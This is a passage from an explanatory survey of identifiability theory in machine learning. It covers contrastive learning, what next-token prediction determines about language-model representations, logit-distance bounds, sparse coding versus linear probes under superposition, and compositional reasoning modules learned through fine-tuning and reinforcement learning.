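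Contrastive learning fits this pattern too, because the learner must pick the second view of an image from a set of candidates. A 2021 theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that latent vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the second view's vector $\tilde z$ scatters around the first view's vector $z$. The log odds between candidates then depend on the inner products $z^\top\tilde z$, and an encoder that reproduces these products recovers $z$ up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues object in a position paper that the theorem assumes equal scatter in all directions, which doesn't describe the effect of the large crops that engineers use.

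With recovery up to a linear map, someone who has labelled examples can use linear regression to recover the finger position from the representation. Without labels, this kind of recovery doesn't separate the finger from the lamp, and even with them it doesn't show which variables cause which. The sphere model also allows little causal dependence between the latent variables, since within a class they scatter equally in every direction around the centre.

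In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear function of the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance of the true variables. It explained 82% with 20 latent variables and 66% with very tight classes. The 2024 paper also reports results for networks trained to name the object in pictures. On real photographs of a robot arm, a linear prediction of one coordinate of the object's position from the network's representation had a correlation of 0.83 with the true coordinate, compared with 0.14 for a prediction from raw pixels.

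The theorem does not explain that last result. The representation had 512 dimensions, so the diversity condition would require at least 513 classes, far more than the dataset has. An ideal classifier's probabilities also wouldn't depend on position unless position helped to identify the object. Something else must have preserved the position, perhaps the network's architecture or the training process.

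### Next-token predictors

A language model usually has far more tokens than coordinates, which makes the diversity condition plausible, but the condition can still fail. Suppose every token's vector has the same last entry. The last coordinate of $f(x)$ then adds the same amount to every token's score and cancels from the probabilities. That coordinate could store whether a text is sarcastic in one model and contain noise in another. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the representation) would detect sarcasm through that coordinate only in the first model, although both models produce the same probabilities.

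*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) characterises this ambiguity without the diversity condition, even for models with different numbers of coordinates. The next-token probabilities determine, up to an invertible linear map, the parts of the vectors that affect them, and leave the rest unconstrained. So if a linear property depends only on the parts that affect the probabilities, it holds either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none.

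For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often roughly parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the effective part, the differences are parallel exactly when the log odds of the first pair are proportional to those of the second, with the same constant in every context. If language has such regularities, every model that fits the same distribution must share them, but the theorem doesn't imply that language has them.

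Later papers also assume that hidden concepts generate the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines when next-token prediction can recover these concepts, and requires that their probabilities change slowly with respect to certain tokens. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a language model's representation linearly encodes the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. One of its conditions is that the context almost determines the concepts. The theorem is about the model's confidence in a concept, not the concept's value. For example, raising the probability that a passage is in the past tense from 99% to 99.9% raises the log odds from 4.6 to 6.9, although the tense stays the same.

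These theorems assume a perfect fit, which real language models can't achieve. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of this form gives every sequence a positive probability, while some sequences never occur. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore study models whose outputs are only close. They prove that two representations are nearly linearly related if the models' logits, the scores before exponentiation, are close enough on average. Ordinary training controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is a much weaker guarantee. If no answer's probability falls below $\tau$, then

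$$(\text{logit distance})^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{divergence}.$$

With 100 classes, $\tau$ is at most 0.01 and the factor is at least 8,500, so a divergence of 0.001 still allows a squared distance of 8.5. With 50,000 tokens, the factor is at least 23 million.

The paper's experiments show that this matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Students that minimised the divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students that minimised the logit distance preserved more of these concepts. The problem may be smaller in larger networks. In the 2025 simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks learned more similar representations, though the widest layers had only 256 units.

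### The gap between theory and practice

The position paper by Reizinger and colleagues is about self-supervised learning, where the labels come from the data themselves, as in next-token prediction and contrastive learning. Because identifiability theory describes only perfectly trained models, it can't explain why initial weights matter, why methods learn at different speeds, or why some latent information disappears from the representation during training. Practitioners often discard a trained network's last layers because earlier ones work better on new tasks, and few theorems explain why they do.

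Evaluation practice also has gaps. Most researchers evaluate image representations by how well they classify ImageNet photographs, so an encoder that preserves an object's orientation scores no higher unless orientation helps to name the object. Reizinger and colleagues propose a "Singular Identifiability Theory" that would cover training dynamics, finite data and architecture. So far it is a research programme with a list of open questions and no theorems of its own.

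The paper also argues that identifiability could explain why different self-supervised models often learn similar representations. That is possible, but the similarity is weak evidence that the models have found the true causes, because models trained on similar photographs may also share the same shortcuts. The paper also reports that the similarity isn't universal.

### More concepts than dimensions

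If a representation has as many dimensions as there are latent variables and is linear in them, a linear probe can recover each one. A language model may have to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, asking what happens when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. They model the activations, the numbers inside the network, as $y=Wz$, where each column of the dictionary $W$ is the direction of one concept and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero.

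The smallest version of their test has three concepts with strengths between 0 and 1. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to tell whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. If the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the rule $y_1>0.5$ is always right in training, because $y_1$ equals $z_1$ when concepts 1 and 2 are active and is never positive when concepts 2 and 3 are active.

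For the new combination, $y_1=z_1-z_3$. With $z_1=0.9$ and $z_3=0.8$, the activations are (0.1, −0.8), and the rule gives the wrong answer, no. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, the rule misses three quarters of the cases in which $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. No other straight line works for all three combinations. The points (0.51, 1) and (−0.49, −1) both have $z_1=0.51$, so they must be on the yes side of the line. Their midpoint, (0.01, 0), would then be on the yes side too, although it has $z_1=0.01$. The boundary is therefore bent in the space of activations, even though it is flat in the space of concepts.

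For each input, sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem to find concept strengths that reproduce the activations while keeping their total small. For (0.1, −0.8), the non-negative solutions are $(0.9+t,\ t,\ 0.8+t)$ with $t\ge0$, and the one with the smallest total has $t=0$, which is correct. The calculation doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training, so it works for a new combination as long as the dictionary is right. A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models, learns a dictionary together with an encoder that computes the strengths in a single pass.

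Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts:

- With the true dictionary, sparse coding predicted the label for new combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size.
- When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts it fell behind the probe.
- Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations, and more training data didn't change this.
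- Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with sparse coding, while keeping its dictionary, barely helped.

The last result suggests that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions were often far from the true ones. This is consistent with a problem Squires and Ravikumar describe, in which the same autoencoder extracts very different concepts from the same data when trained from a different random seed.

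There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets, using activations from the small model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tests included no withheld combinations, so they show that sparse coding is feasible at this scale but not that it performs better under distribution shift.

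### Reusable steps in language-model reasoning

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies new combinations in written reasoning. In its model, a hierarchy of hidden discrete choices produces each solution. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select the routing, which is the earlier result that the next step uses.

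They prove that, under several conditions, the distribution of solutions for each type of problem determines these choices and the links between them, up to relabelling. One condition is that different choices leave different visible traces. After $2(x+3)=14$, for instance, the line $x+3=7$ shows that the solver divided first, while $2x+6=14$ shows that the solver expanded the bracket. Another is that each context allows only a few valid choices. When adding 58 and 67 by hand, for example, the solver gets 8 + 7 = 15 and has to write 5 and carry 1.

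Identified modules can solve a new problem if every local combination the problem requires occurred somewhere in training. A similar condition applied to generating an image of a peacock eating rice in the earlier work on image generation.

Kong and colleagues use this to explain why developers combine two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions, which often show a skill in only one setting. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers. Suppose the model uses a step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of attempts with the step and 10% of attempts without it. The step then appears in 36% of the rewarded attempts, so training reinforces it. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a step that the model never uses.

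To test this, they built tasks from 24 string operations and 10 routing patterns. A model that had imitated three-step solutions then had further training by reinforcement learning. On four-step problems with unseen combinations, accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single steps | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

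Training on single steps helped much less than training on combinations of steps, as the condition on local combinations predicts. In another experiment, the worked solutions left out four operations that were included in reinforcement learning. Final accuracy on unseen three-step problems was 36%, compared with 55% when the worked solutions covered every operation.

These results are evidence that the models do more than repeat whole problems from training. They also show how much the models depend on having seen the parts used together, a form of broad coverage. An accuracy of 42.6% is far from the exact recombination the theorem describes. The experiments measured answers and did not check whether the network contains separate modules.

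Kong and colleagues checked their account on a real model by comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 mathematics problems. The version trained with more reinforcement learning combined skills in more varied short sequences, which fits their account but could have other causes.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers can test whether broad data explain a model's success by removing everything that resembles the test condition from the training data and retraining the model. A large drop in accuracy would support this explanation. The experiment requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain, so it is much easier with small open models than with the largest ones.

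Evidence that a model has implicitly recovered a causal variable should come from conditions absent from training. One could fit a readout of the finger position on some combinations of finger, cube and lamp, and test it on others. If the model has recovered the finger position, changing the representation along the finger's direction should change the model's prediction for the cube but not for the lamp. A readout that works only on familiar data is weak evidence, because it may depend on a correlated variable. A linear readout may also fail even though the information is present, since under superposition extracting it may require sparse coding.

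A model's reliance on fragile features shows up when a strong shift breaks a correlation but leaves the causes of the target alone, as when someone holds the marble still. A model that passes many such tests may still fail the next one, so no finite set of tests can establish the robustness that the theorem about agents and causal models assumes.

The answer may also differ between variables in the same model. A model could have recovered the position of objects in a form that still works in new combinations, yet handle unusual lighting only because its training data included many examples of it. For language, even the test with withheld combinations still needs suitable data. In March 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts.
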